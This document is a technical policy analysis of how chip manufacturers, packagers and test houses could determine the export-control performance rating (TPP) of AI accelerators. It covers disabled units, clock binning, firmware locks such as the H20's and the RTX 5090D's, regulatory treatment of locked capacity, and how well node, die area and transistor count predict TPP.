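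Cutting each unit to exactly a quarter of the H100's throughput per cycle would be a natural design choice, for example by leaving on one of its four tensor cores or by having all four accept work a quarter as often. The H20's throughput is close to a quarter, but whether it is exactly a quarter depends on its tensor-core clock. Pedersen and colleagues confirm that the H100's tensor cores run at 1,830 MHz. If the H20's run at that speed too, each unit does about 1,037 FP8 multiply-accumulates per cycle, against 1,024 for an exact quarter of the H100's 4,096. At 1,979 MHz, each unit does about 959. An exact quarter requires 1,853 MHz, which none of these sources reports.

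The published specifications are also slightly inconsistent. They list 44 TFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but 78 units at 1,979 MHz should reach 39.5. The listing may predate the final configuration, but that is a guess.

NVIDIA hasn't said how it imposed the limit. It could have used fuses, firmware that sets the limit at start-up, or new masks. New masks would mean the H20 had its own design file, which a foundry might notice, but the timing makes them unlikely. Patel and colleagues reported on 9 November 2023 that NVIDIA already had H20 samples. The government had published the new rules on 17 October, and processing a wafer takes months. Unless NVIDIA began a redesign before it knew the limits, those samples came from existing wafers.

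Much of the public discussion is inference from specifications. A commenter in the forum thread *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well* concluded that NVIDIA must have weakened circuits inside the units as well as disabling whole units. The commenter compared 148 TFLOPS for the H20 with 1,979 for the H100, but the first is a dense rate and the second a sparse one, which doubles the gap. The conclusion still holds when both rates are dense, because the H100's rate per unit is 3.95 times the H20's.

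NVIDIA could have reached almost the same TPP by enabling only 20 units at full speed, since each H100 unit contributes about 120. It presumably preferred 78 weakened units because the units also do ordinary arithmetic and move data, and those functions didn't put the chip over the limit. The H20's 32-bit arithmetic, at 44 TFLOPS, gives a TPP of only 1,408. In the general-purpose benchmark that Mujtaba cites, the H20 scored 29% below a 132-unit H100. Testing a finished H20 that way would lead someone to badly underestimate how far its TPP had fallen.

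### Other generations

The A100, from 2020, has 128 compute units on its die, and NVIDIA enables 108 of them in the standard product. *LEONARDO* (2023) describes a custom version with 124 enabled units, which NVIDIA supplied for the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. At the standard clock speed, the 16 extra units would raise TPP from 4,992 to about 5,730.

The standard A100 is also close enough to a threshold that disabling a few more units would change its export tier. Its die measures 826 mm², so its performance density is 6.04, and both its TPP and its performance density place it in the upper tier. A chip from the same wafer with 102 units enabled instead of 108 would have a TPP of 4,715 and a performance density of 5.71, which would put it in the lower tier.

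A foundry could not apply a standard correction for disabled units, because the disabled share varies by product. The A100's predecessor, the V100, had 84 units on a die of 815 mm², and NVIDIA enabled 80 of them, according to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018). The disabled share was therefore 5% for the V100, compared with 16% for the standard A100, 3% for Leonardo's A100, 8% for the H100 SXM, 21% for the H100 PCIe and 46% for the H20.

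### Which reductions are permanent

A blown fuse is permanent, so a unit disabled only by a fuse stays off. A limit in firmware or a driver may look the same from outside but still be reversible. In the case of the missing ROPs, TechPowerUp thought an update could restore them if a software bug had hidden them, but that NVIDIA was unlikely to have a way to re-enable them if fuses had disabled them.

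For the GH100 products, NVIDIA publishes how many units the H100 has enabled but not how the rest are disabled. Fuses are the usual method, so the missing 12, 30 or 66 units can reasonably be treated as permanently disabled. But no public document establishes that the H20's fourfold reduction in performance per unit is permanent. If firmware alone imposed it, removing the limit would raise the chip's TPP from 2,368 to about 9,360, nearly twice the upper threshold, with the same 78 units enabled.

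## Clock speed and testing: where performance is first measured

Even if a foundry knew how many compute units a product has enabled and what each one does per cycle, it would still need the clock speed to calculate TPP. That speed depends partly on the silicon, which varies from die to die, and partly on how much power the designer allows the finished product. Nobody can measure the speed until a tester powers up the chip, so the companies that test chips can have performance data that a foundry or packager lacks.

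### What limits the clock

A chip works in steps. At each tick of the clock, registers (small storage cells) release their values into the logic, and the results have to reach the next registers before the next tick. The slowest of these paths sets the limit:

maximum clock = 1 / delay of the slowest path

At the H100's 1.83 GHz, a signal has 546 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to get through a few dozen gates and the wires between them. If the slowest path took 5% longer, the chip would have to slow to 1.74 GHz to avoid wrong results.

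The designer sets the paths in the layout and can shorten them by spreading a multiplication over more cycles. The delay along each path also depends on voltage and temperature. Transistors switch faster at a higher supply voltage. Heat raises the resistance of the metal wires and increases leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. Chips also have built-in protection against overheating. The H100 PCIe card, according to NVIDIA's November 2022 product brief, halves its clock when the chip is 2°C over its operating limit and shuts down at 5°C over.

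Designers predict path delays before manufacture with timing-analysis software, which uses transistor models supplied by the foundry. A foundry that had extracted a netlist could run the same kind of analysis and roughly estimate the maximum clock speed at any given voltage, but it wouldn't know which voltage the designer would choose for the product.

### Why dies from one wafer differ

Wafer processing is never perfectly uniform, so transistor gate lengths vary both within a wafer and between wafers. A transistor with a slightly short gate switches faster but leaks more current, and a long gate has the opposite effect. A die with fast transistors can therefore reach a given clock speed at a lower voltage, but it wastes more power through leakage.

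Researchers have measured the consequences many times. *ClusterBench* (2026) cites one study of about two thousand processor and memory modules and another of several hundred GPUs. *PRISM* (2025) timed the same matrix multiplication on chips from four NVIDIA generations in working training clusters, and found that times differed between chips by 1.6% to 14%. In most runs on A100s, clock speeds differed by 500 MHz, over a third of the chip's 1,410 MHz boost clock.

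Some of this variation comes from temperature rather than the silicon, because a chip in a hot part of a server slows down. *GEM* (2026) found that the same chips in a server remained the slowest and fastest as the workload grew. Lasting differences between dies or in cooling would each explain that. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of H100s and H200s under power caps, reports notable differences between individual chips, while measurements on any one chip varied by less than 5%.

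This variation does not change the legal TPP, which uses the maker's claimed rate for every chip sold under the same specification. But because of it, an inspector who measured a single chip could be off by several percent.

### Power and the choice of clock

Each time a gate switches, it charges or discharges the wires attached to it, which takes energy. The power this uses is called dynamic power:

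P ∝ C × V² × f

C is the capacitance of the circuits that switch (how much charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock. Leakage adds to the power drawn. A higher clock normally needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to the clock, which is a reasonable approximation in the middle of a chip's range, power rises with the cube of the clock, so a 10% higher clock takes 33% more power.

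This is how the same die ends up with different clocks in the H100's 700 W SXM module, which runs 132 units at 1.83 GHz, and its 350 W PCIe card, which has 114. If capacitance is proportional to the number of enabled units, the card's clock should be about

1.83 GHz × (½ × 132 / 114)^(1/3) ≈ 1.53 GHz.

NVIDIA specifies 1.62 GHz for the card's tensor cores, 6% above the calculated clock. That is close for a calculation that leaves out leakage and memory power. The calculation also assumes that the card draws its full power limit at the specified clock, but chips often can't hold that clock under heavy load. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which power limits lowered the clock of H100-generation chips during tensor-core work.

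A low-power version of a chip can still have a high TPP because power scales with the cube of clock speed. With all 132 units on, halving the power would lower the clock, and therefore TPP, by only 21%.

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, fits the relation less neatly. The October 2025 datasheet lists a 1,000 W version with 4.5 petaFLOPS of dense FP8 and a 1,200 W version with 5 petaFLOPS, which give TPPs of 36,000 and 40,000. The 20% more power should allow a 6% higher clock, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does gain about 7%, but the tensor cores gain 11%. Rounding may account for some of the gap. The datasheet gives neither clocks nor unit counts, so the faster version may also have more units enabled. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Fully-Enabled Blackwell B200 GPUs Consume Up To 1200W* noted at launch that nobody outside the company knew whether the 1,000 W version was cut down. It put a 700 W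 version at about 70% of full performance, while the cube relation predicts 84%. Memory and data links use power that doesn't shrink with the clock, which would leave a smaller share of the power for the compute units at 700 W.

A designer can change a chip's power limit very late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, an unofficial source reported that NVIDIA had raised the limit of its Rubin chip from 1.8 to 2.3 kW. The report came after NVIDIA had announced full production, and the company hadn't confirmed the change. If all the extra power went into the clock, clock speed could rise by about 8% without any change to the wafer.

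### Base, boost and maximum clock

The base clock is the speed a maker expects a chip to hold under heavy load within its power limit. The boost clock is the highest speed the chip is specified to reach when power and temperature allow. The physical maximum clock is the fastest speed at which a particular die still gives correct results at a safe voltage. It differs from die to die, and makers don't publish it.

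Peak rates on datasheets are based on the boost clock, and so is TPP, because the rule uses the highest rate the maker claims. NVIDIA's 2022 white paper on the H100 treats "peak clock" and "boost clock" as synonyms for data-centre chips. The H100 PCIe card's TPP was 12,800 under the white paper's preliminary rates and 12,104 under the final specifications.

If a chip has two boost clocks, TPP depends on the one for the tensor cores. The H100 PCIe card's product brief lists a boost clock of 1,755 MHz. In *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, users worked out why that clock doesn't reproduce the advertised 756 TFLOPS. The card's 114 units each do 2,048 FP16 multiply-accumulates per cycle, which gives 756 TFLOPS only at 1,620 MHz. The final version of the white paper lists 1,620 MHz as the card's tensor-core boost clock. Using 1,755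 MHz instead would overestimate TPP by 8%.

Supercomputer operators have long had to choose between these clocks, because they report a theoretical peak next to each benchmark result. The page *peak FLOPS*, on supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's website, gives three clocks for the A100. The boost clock is 1,410 MHz. NVIDIA used to calculate the peak from the 1,305 MHz that the chip could sustain during the benchmark. The supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz, which gave a lower theoretical peak and so made its machines look more efficient.

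| Chip | Clock | Frequency | TPP at that clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Base | 1,095 MHz | 3,880 |
| A100 | Sustained in the benchmark | 1,305 MHz | 4,620 |
| A100 | Boost | 1,410 MHz | 4,992 |
| H100 PCIe | Base | 1,125 MHz | 8,400 |
| H100 PCIe | Boost, tensor cores | 1,620 MHz | 12,104 |
| H100 PCIe | Boost, other circuits | 1,755 MHz | 13,110 |

The choice of clock affects the A100's export tier but not the H100's. The A100 reaches the TPP threshold of 4,800 at 1,356 MHz, only 4% below its boost clock, so either of its lower clocks would put it in the lower tier.

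Designers also sell the same chip at several boost clocks. The forum thread lists tensor-core rates of 112 to 130 TFLOPS for different versions of the V100. With 80 units enabled, these rates correspond to clocks of 1.37 to 1.59 GHz and TPPs of about 1,790 to 2,080. A foundry that knew everything about the V100 except its clock would still have had a 16% uncertainty in the TPP.

### What each test measures

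Foundries take the first measurements for their own use. They print test transistors and ring oscillators in the narrow strips between dies. A ring oscillator is a small loop of gates that switches back and forth at a rate that depends on transistor speed. The results show whether a wafer's transistors are fast or slow, but not the clock speed of any product, which also depends on the designer's circuits and choice of voltage.

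At wafer probe, the tester checks each die for short circuits, measures its leakage, and runs test patterns through its logic. Circuits built into the die test its memories. Much of this testing runs well below full speed because it is hard to deliver several hundred watts through fine needles and to cool a bare wafer. Ring oscillators inside the die can still be used to estimate its speed. The wafer map lists only a code, or bin, for each die, but the detailed log may also contain a separate result for each compute unit.

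The same testers usually program the fuses, at probe, final test or both. The fuses record which units are disabled, and often also store the die's identity number and the voltages it needs at different clock speeds. The log can include the full string of bits, but not the designer's key for decoding it.

Packagers use the probe map to pick good dies. They also inspect the joints and check for broken connections, neither of which requires measuring speed.

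At final test, the packaged chip runs at full speed, and the test program can search for the lowest voltage at which the chip works at each clock speed. The designer uses these results to sort chips into products by how fast they run and how much power they need, a process called speed binning.

Suppose, using made-up voltages, that two dies have to run at 1.62 GHz on a 350 W card. The first works at 0.80 V and draws 300 W. The second needs 0.88 V, so it draws (0.88 / 0.80)² = 1.21 times as much, or 363 W, which exceeds the card's limit. With 132 working units at 1.83 GHz, the second die would draw about 610 W by the cube relation, so it would fit in a 700 W module. The die with slower transistors would then be in the product with the higher TPP, so even a foundry that knew each die's transistor speed couldn't use it to rank the finished products by TPP.

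Burn-in keeps chips at raised voltage and temperature for hours, so that weak ones fail in the factory rather than after delivery. It mostly produces failure counts, which are little help in working out TPP. Because the stress can slow transistors slightly, companies often test speed again afterwards. For some products, they skip burn-in or run it only on samples.

In a system-level test, the chip sits on a board much like the one in the final product, starts up with the designer's firmware and runs real software for minutes at a time. If that software includes large matrix multiplications and records their speed, the operator gets a nearly direct measurement of the rate in the TPP formula. The measured rate is normally somewhat below the theoretical peak, as it was for the H20.

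The designer normally owns the test program and the results, whichever company runs a step. Contracts set how much of the results that company may keep or analyse.

| Step | Who usually runs it | What the operator can see | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test structures between dies | Foundry | Transistor speed and leakage | Foundry |
| Wafer probe | Foundry, OSAT or specialist test house | Bin codes, leakage, possibly results for each unit | Designer |
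| Fuse programming | Whoever runs the tester | The bits written | Designer |
| Packaging | OSAT or foundry | Number of dies and memory stacks; faulty connections | Packager, with the designer's drawings |
| Final test | OSAT, foundry or specialist test house | Bin codes, voltages, power, possibly clocks | Designer |
| Burn-in | OSAT or specialist test house | Failure counts | Designer |
| System-level test | OSAT, test house, board manufacturer or designer | Clocks and speed of real software, if logged | Designer |

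### What a test company could work out

A manufacturer that runs probe and final test can hold data on enabled units and clock speed, two of the TPP inputs missing from the layout file.

Test data can be hard to interpret because a log may identify tests only by number. If 144 consecutive tests gave nearly identical results, an analyst could guess that the die has 144 units, but a designer could easily hide this pattern by shuffling the order of the tests. Clock speed is also hard to determine because the tester typically supplies a slow reference signal, which a circuit on the die multiplies to reach gigahertz speeds. The multiplier is set somewhere in the designer's test patterns.

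Even a complete reading would not show how much each unit does per cycle. If a test house found 132 enabled units at 1.83 GHz and assumed that each did as much per cycle as an A100 unit, it would calculate a TPP of 7,916, half the H100's true figure. A foundry that also tests the chip is better placed because it could combine the test log with an analysis of the layout, but contracts could still prevent this. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the problem of confidential design files even for foundries that keep a wafer through packaging and testing, and designers have as much reason to protect their test results.

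The Bureau treats testing as a source of knowledge about performance. Its 2025 rule lets companies that have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips apply for approved status, on the grounds that others can't attest to the specifications of chips they haven't handled. But an approved OSAT attests to the estimated transistor count of the finished package, not its speed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the US chip industry, objected to this in its comments on the rule, arguing that only the company doing the packaging can validate the transistor count, not one offering only test services. It asked the Bureau to restrict approval to companies that design or package chips. The association didn't explain the technical reason, but the claim is plausible. A wafer-test company has to know the spacing of the dies to position its needles, so it can work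 out their area. But it doesn't need to know how many dies will share a package, and a final-test company receives the package already closed.

The Bureau's initial list of approved OSATs includes Ardentec, Doosan Tesna and KESM, whose main business is testing. It also includes TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which can make, package and test a chip themselves. When a customer splits this work among companies, the foundry knows the node and die area, the packager knows how many dies and memory stacks are inside, and the test company has the speed data. They would still need the designer's key to the test results and the rate of each unit to calculate TPP from their combined records.

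## Firmware and drivers: limits set after packaging

A chip's compute units and speed grade are settled once it passes its final test, but it still needs software to run, and the designer can use that software to hold the chip below the speed its circuits could reach. Two products can therefore have different TPPs even if the foundry, packager and test company handled identical parts.

### What runs on a finished chip

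The first code to run is usually a small program that the foundry builds into the die's circuitry, so nobody can change it later. It loads the boot firmware from a flash memory chip on the board. The boot firmware reads the fuses, starts the memory and sets the permitted clocks, voltages and power. Power-management code then runs on a small controller inside the chip and adjusts the clock many times a second to stay within those limits. The driver, which runs on the server's main processor, sends work to the chip and often loads more firmware onto it at each start.

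| Software | Where it is usually stored | TPP factors it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Flash memory on the board | Highest permitted clock; sometimes enabled units and the rate of each format |
| Power-management code | Flash memory or the driver's files | Clock the chip reaches under load |
| Driver | The server's disk | Which formats programs can use; sometimes clock limits and the rate of particular work |

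Firmware and drivers determine how much of the existing hardware a customer can use, but they cannot add multipliers to the die.

A power cap affects TPP only indirectly. If a data centre lowers the cap on an H100 from 700 W to 500 W, the chip slows down under heavy load, but its legal TPP stays at 15,832 because the rule uses the rate NVIDIA advertises. TPP would fall only if NVIDIA sold a 500 W version with a lower advertised rate.

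### A gaming card held just under the limit

The RTX 5090D, a gaming card that NVIDIA announced for China in January 2025, is the clearest case of a chip whose TPP was reduced while its other specifications stayed the same. According to TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025), it has the same 21,760 arithmetic cores, base and boost clocks, and memory as the ordinary RTX 5090. Only the advertised AI rate differs, at 2,375 TOPS for the 5090D and 3,352 for the 5090.

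Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports a TPP of 4,750 for the RTX 5090D. That fits if the advertised 2,375 TOPS is for sparse 4-bit arithmetic, since halving it and multiplying by 4 bits gives 4,750. The same calculation gives 6,704 for the RTX 5090. As a gaming card, the 5090D only has to stay below 4,800.

The size of the cut suggests that NVIDIA used an adjustable limit. Each of the card's 170 compute units has four tensor cores. Switching off one per unit would have left TPP at about 5,030, which is still too high, and switching off two would have left it at about 3,350. The 29% cut comes much closer to the TPP limit than either. NVIDIA could have produced it by running the tensor cores at 1.71 GHz instead of 2.41 GHz, or by making them skip some cycles.

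NVIDIA hasn't said how it limited the RTX 5090D. Before the launch, TechPowerUp reported that the company would leave the die intact and lock features through firmware. A user of the Chinese forum Chiphell then described a card that locked itself about three seconds after detecting certain AI or cryptocurrency work. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* inferred from this that NVIDIA relied on the driver, the firmware or both. This is only one user's account. A lock that reacts to particular programs also differs from a lower peak rate for all matrix arithmetic, so the card may have had both. The lower rate is better established, because Lilly's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* reports it from NVIDIA's own product page.

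NVIDIA had cut the hardware in the previous model, the RTX 4090D. TechPowerUp lists 114 enabled units, compared with 128 on the RTX 4090, and a boost clock of 2.52 GHz for both cards. Each unit does 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so the TPPs are about 4,707 and 5,285. TechPowerUp also heard before the launch that NVIDIA would limit overclocking (running a chip above its specified clock). But according to Tom's Hardware, the power limit stayed unlocked and owners could recover the lost performance. The card needs only a 2% higher clock to reach 4,800. Because TPP depends on the advertised rate, an owner's overclocking wouldn't obviously change the legal figure, but it would change if a manufacturer advertised the higher clock.

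### Limits that leave TPP unchanged

Some of the best-known limits of this kind don't affect TPP. When a tensor core multiplies 16-bit numbers, it can add the products in 16 bits or in 32 bits, which is more accurate. Several generations of NVIDIA gaming cards run the 32-bit mode at half the speed of the 16-bit mode. NVIDIA's specifications for the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, list about 114 TFLOPS with 16-bit sums and 57 with 32-bit sums. The Quadro RTX 6000, a professional card with the same die, reaches about 130 TFLOPS in both modes. NVIDIA hasn't said how it enforces the difference.

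Only the faster mode counts, so the gaming card's TPP is about 1,820. An inspector who tested only the slower mode would get half that, about 910, and could wrongly conclude that the chip was below the lowest threshold, 1,600.

NVIDIA's 2021 mining limiter shows how a software limit can fail. In February, NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. Ethereum mining depends mainly on memory reads, and the limiter didn't lower the card's matrix rate or its TPP. According to NVIDIA, the driver, the firmware and the chip checked each other to prevent anyone from removing the limit. Within weeks, the company mistakenly published a test driver that removed it in some configurations. NVIDIA extended the limiter to other cards in the series, but outsiders soon found a workaround for those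 as well, according to Tom's Hardware.

Intel has openly charged customers to unlock features already built into its chips. In 2010 it offered a paid code that unlocked extra cache and Hyper-Threading, which lets one core run two tasks, on a cheap processor. It later tried again with server chips. Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, submitted a Linux driver that uses licences to activate additional features after manufacture. The commercial version, Intel On Demand, covered accelerators for tasks such as copying data, compression and encryption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, customers could pay once for permanent activation or pay based on use.

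Customers objected to paying extra for circuits they had already bought. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* calls adoption narrow and inconsistent. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that Intel archived the software in November 2025 and that its newer Granite Rapids processors lack the scheme. None of these accelerators multiplies matrices, so activating them didn't change TPP. But a designer could apply the same method to tensor cores. With usage-based payment, a chip's TPP could rise and fall with the customer's subscription.

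### How long each limit lasts

How far someone can rely on the TPP declared at shipment depends on where the designer keeps the limit.

A limit made with fuses is the most reliable, because an update cannot restore a blown fuse. But a fuse only stores a bit, which a circuit or firmware must then act on. If the bit directly controls a circuit that cuts off a compute unit, the declared TPP should hold for the life of the chip. If firmware reads the bit and switches units off accordingly, different firmware could ignore the bit and remove the limit. The two designs look the same from outside, so a declaration that a unit is "fused off" is much more useful if the designer also explains what the fuse controls.

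Signed firmware gives weaker assurance. The designer attaches a digital signature made with a secret key, and the chip checks it before running the code. A customer can't raise the clock just by editing the firmware, because the altered version would fail the check. But the designer can sign a new version without the limit at any time, and a stolen key or a flaw in the checking code could let others run firmware without it. A TPP figure that depends on signed firmware describes the chip well at shipment, but relying on it later means trusting the designer's future releases and the security of its key. A regulator would also want to know which firmware version the chip is running.

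If only the driver enforces the limit, the declared figure is a poor guide to what the chip can do a year later, because the owner controls the computer and can replace the driver. Some chips accept only driver components with a valid signature, which makes the limit about as strong as one in signed firmware. Without such a check, it is safer to assume that a determined owner can reach the full rate.

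Removing the RTX 5090D's limit would raise its TPP by 41%, far less than the H20's possible fourfold increase.

### Whether locked capacity counts

Export rules could be based on either the performance the silicon is capable of or the performance available to the buyer. For the RTX 5090D, the first gives a TPP of 6,704, which is above the limit, and the second gives 4,750, which is below it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's technical note on TPP calls for the theoretical maximum but accepts the advertised rate, and it doesn't specify whether capacity that is present but locked counts. Counting everything in the silicon would stop companies from getting under a threshold with a weak software lock. Taken literally, though, that approach could also include working units that a fuse has permanently disabled. Using the advertised rate avoids that problem, but the note sets no standard for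 how secure the lock behind a lower rate must be.

The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this question for an older measure in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), which explains the 64-bit measure that the US adopted for computers that year. The guide covers a computer that becomes faster when the customer pays the manufacturer an additional fee. The machine is rated as shipped, assuming that only the manufacturer or its authorised agent can raise the performance, and the rating is recalculated if one of them later does. Spare processors that are hidden from the programmer don't count. If a machine has several modes, the fastest one counts.

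This guidance is relevant because the Bureau rated machines as shipped even though the older definition also specifies the "maximum value theoretically possible". The wording of the TPP note seems to come from that definition, since the older text refers to claims in "a manual or brochure" and the note has "annual or brochure", which looks like a copying error. But the guide concerns whole computers and a different formula, and the TPP note doesn't incorporate it.

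Another clue is the original 2022 version of entry 3A090, which covered chips that had, or were "programmable to have", a certain data rate to other chips. The Bureau thus had wording for capacity that a customer could switch on later, but didn't use it in the definition of TPP.

A newer rule covers software keys, the licence codes that let customers use software or hardware. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security generally controlled such a key at the same level as the product it unlocks, but made an exception for keys that unlock dormant functions in a product already in use. The Bureau acknowledged that unlocking can turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one, but said only that its existing policies on this "vary by category", and invited comments. Its regulations include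 the exception and note that added features may affect a product's classification. So if a designer sold a key that raised a chip's TPP above 4,800, the chip could become controlled at that point. The rule doesn't specify whether the chip should have counted as controlled from the start.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* guidance, encryption that needs a licence key doesn't bring a product under the main encryption entry until someone activates it, provided the activation mechanism is secure. If it isn't, the locked encryption counts. The Bureau could apply the same test to TPP, but 3A090 contains no similar provision.

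The January 2026 licensing rule for China requires a US laboratory to confirm TPP before export, but this doesn't resolve the matter either. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows the laboratory to test a sample from each batch and refers it to the same definition of TPP. Running a chip with its current firmware isn't enough to establish what it could do with another version. The exporter must also explain any changes to the model's specifications since launch. That should reveal a cut made for the Chinese market under the same model name, but the exporter doesn't have to prove that the cut is permanent.

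Overall, the evidence favours rating a chip as sold if only its maker can lift the limit. The case for this is much weaker if the owner can lift it, because the 2006 answer assumes that the owner can't. The Bureau hasn't settled either question for TPP.

The uncertainty is greatest for a foundry or packager, which often ships the chip before anyone has added the board and its firmware. The package may already contain a fuse limit by then, but any limit in the board's firmware or the driver comes later. If an approved designer sells the same package with two versions of the firmware, its datasheets can truthfully give two TPP figures, and the packager cannot tell which will apply to a particular package.

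## How closely node, die area and transistor count track TPP

A foundry can't see a chip's enabled units, clock or firmware limits, but it knows the process node and the area of each die, from which it can roughly estimate the transistor count. Node, die area and transistor count all limit how many multipliers a chip can hold, so they should correlate with TPP. Published specifications show how closely they do, although published chips are far from a random sample of what a foundry makes.

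### Seventeen chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, records all these quantities in its database of AI hardware. The entry for the A100 lists a 7 nm process, a die area of 826 mm², 54.2 billion transistors and 5.0 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. TPP under the export rule is measured in trillions of bit-operations per second, so the A100's TPP is about 5,000.

The table extends this comparison to 17 chips, using mostly their makers' specifications. The sign ≈ marks an estimate or inference. For packages with several logic dies, area and transistor count are totals across those dies.

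| Chip | Node | Logic area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | Best dense rate (trillions/s) | TPP | TPP per mm² | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 815 | 21.1 | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | 2.5 | 95 |
| Google TPU v3 (2018) | 16 nm | Under 700 | 10 | 123 at 16 bits | 1,968 | Over 2.8 | 197 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 7 nm | 624 | Not published | 256 at 16 bits | 4,096 | 6.6 | – |
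| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 826 | 54.2 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 6.0 | 92 |
| AMD MI100 (2020) | 7 nm | 750 | 25.6 | 185 at 16 bits | 2,954 | 3.9 | 115 |
| Google TPU v4 (2020) | 7 nm | Under 600 | 22 | 275 at 16 bits | 4,400 | Over 7.3 | 200 |
| AMD MI250X (2021) | 6 nm | ≈1,450 | 58.2 | 383 at 16 bits | 6,128 | ≈4.2 | 105 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM (2022) | 5 nm | 814 | 80 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 198 |
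| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (2022) | 5 nm | 609 | 76.3 | 661 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 8.7 | 69 |
| Apple M1 Ultra (2022) | 5 nm | ≈860 | 114 | 21 at 32 bits (graphics part) | ≈1,000 | ≈1.2 | ≈9 |
| NVIDIA H20 (2023) | 5 nm | ≈814 | ≈80 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | ≈2.9 | ≈30 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 5 and 6 nm | ≈2,400 | 153 | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,919 | ≈8.7 | 137 |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 5 nm | ≈1,600 | 208 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | ≈23 | 173 |
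| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 5 nm | ≈1,600 | 208 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | ≈34 | 260 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 3 and 6 nm | Not published | 185 | 10,066 at 6 bits | 60,400 | – | 326 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026, preliminary) | 3 nm | ≈1,600 | 336 | 17,500 at 8 bits | 140,000 | ≈88 | 417 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 2 and 3 nm | Not published | 320 | 20,100 at 8 bits | 161,000 | – | 503 |

Despite their names, NVIDIA's 4N and 4NP processes both belong to the 5 nm family. The US think tank IFP lists the H200 with the same single GH100 die as the H100, so the H200 would have the same values in every column.

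Apple's M1 Ultra, a desktop processor, is the only chip here not designed mainly for AI or graphics. Its graphics circuits do 21 trillion 32-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 672. Apple also lists 22 trillion operations per second for the chip's neural-network circuits but doesn't give the number format. If these are 16-bit operations, they add 352, bringing the total to about 1,000.

The gaps are mostly in the recent rows. Del Sozzo and colleagues found NVIDIA's public documents less complete from the Blackwell generation (B200 and B300) onwards, and inferred some values. A foundry would still know the die area, because it makes the dies.

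### How well each quantity fits

R², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line accounts for. The values below come from separate ordinary least-squares fits of the logarithm of TPP on the logarithms of node, die area and transistor count. The fits use logarithms because TPP varies 80-fold among the accelerators, and the two largest chips would otherwise dominate the result.

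| Quantity | Chips in the fit | Number | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic area | Accelerators with a known or estimated area | 13 | 0.56 |
| Logic area | Only those with a single logic die | 7 | 0.02 |
| Process node | All accelerators in the table | 15 | 0.74 |
| Transistor count | Accelerators with a known or inferred count | 14 | 0.83 |
| Transistor count | The same, without the H20 | 13 | 0.92 |
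| Transistor count | The 14 accelerators plus the RTX 4090 and M1 Ultra | 16 | 0.63 |

The samples are small and hand-picked, and some rows are not independent. For example, the H100 and H20 share a die. The samples also differ from line to line because makers don't publish every figure. The second decimal place therefore means little, but the ranking of node, die area and transistor count is plausible.

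### Die area

The V100, A100 and H100 have die areas of 815, 826 and 814 mm². These areas differ by less than 2%, while the chips' TPPs are 2,000, 4,992 and 15,832, almost an eightfold range. The H20 has the same die area as the H100, but its TPP is close to the V100's.

The areas are similar because designers of top accelerators have for years made dies close to the maximum size lithography allows. At that limit, they can raise the TPP of a single die only by fitting more circuitry into the same area or running it faster. Area then stops tracking performance at the top of the range, where export rules matter most.

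Including packages with several dies improves the fit to 0.56, since a package with two large dies tends to be newer and faster than a package with one. A packager can use the number of dies per package, but a foundry often can't. The relation is also loose among large packages. The MI300X has about 1.5 times the logic area of the B200 but only 58% of its TPP. Part of the MI300X's area is 6 nm dies that handle cache and data traffic rather than matrix arithmetic.

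Arithmetic units can take up a small share of a chip's area. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) gives an area breakdown for Occamy, a research processor with two 12 nm compute dies. Groups of compute clusters take up 39% of each die, the memory interface 25% and the link to the other die 11%. The clusters fill 83% of each group, and the processor cores fill 44% of each cluster. The cores therefore take up about 14% of the die (39% × 83% × 44%), and the multipliers are only one part of each core. Occamy isn't a commercial accelerator, and a chip like the H100 may well use a larger share of its area for arithmetic. But companies rarely publish such breakdowns, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the few analysts who work them out from finished chips have covered only a small number of GPUs.

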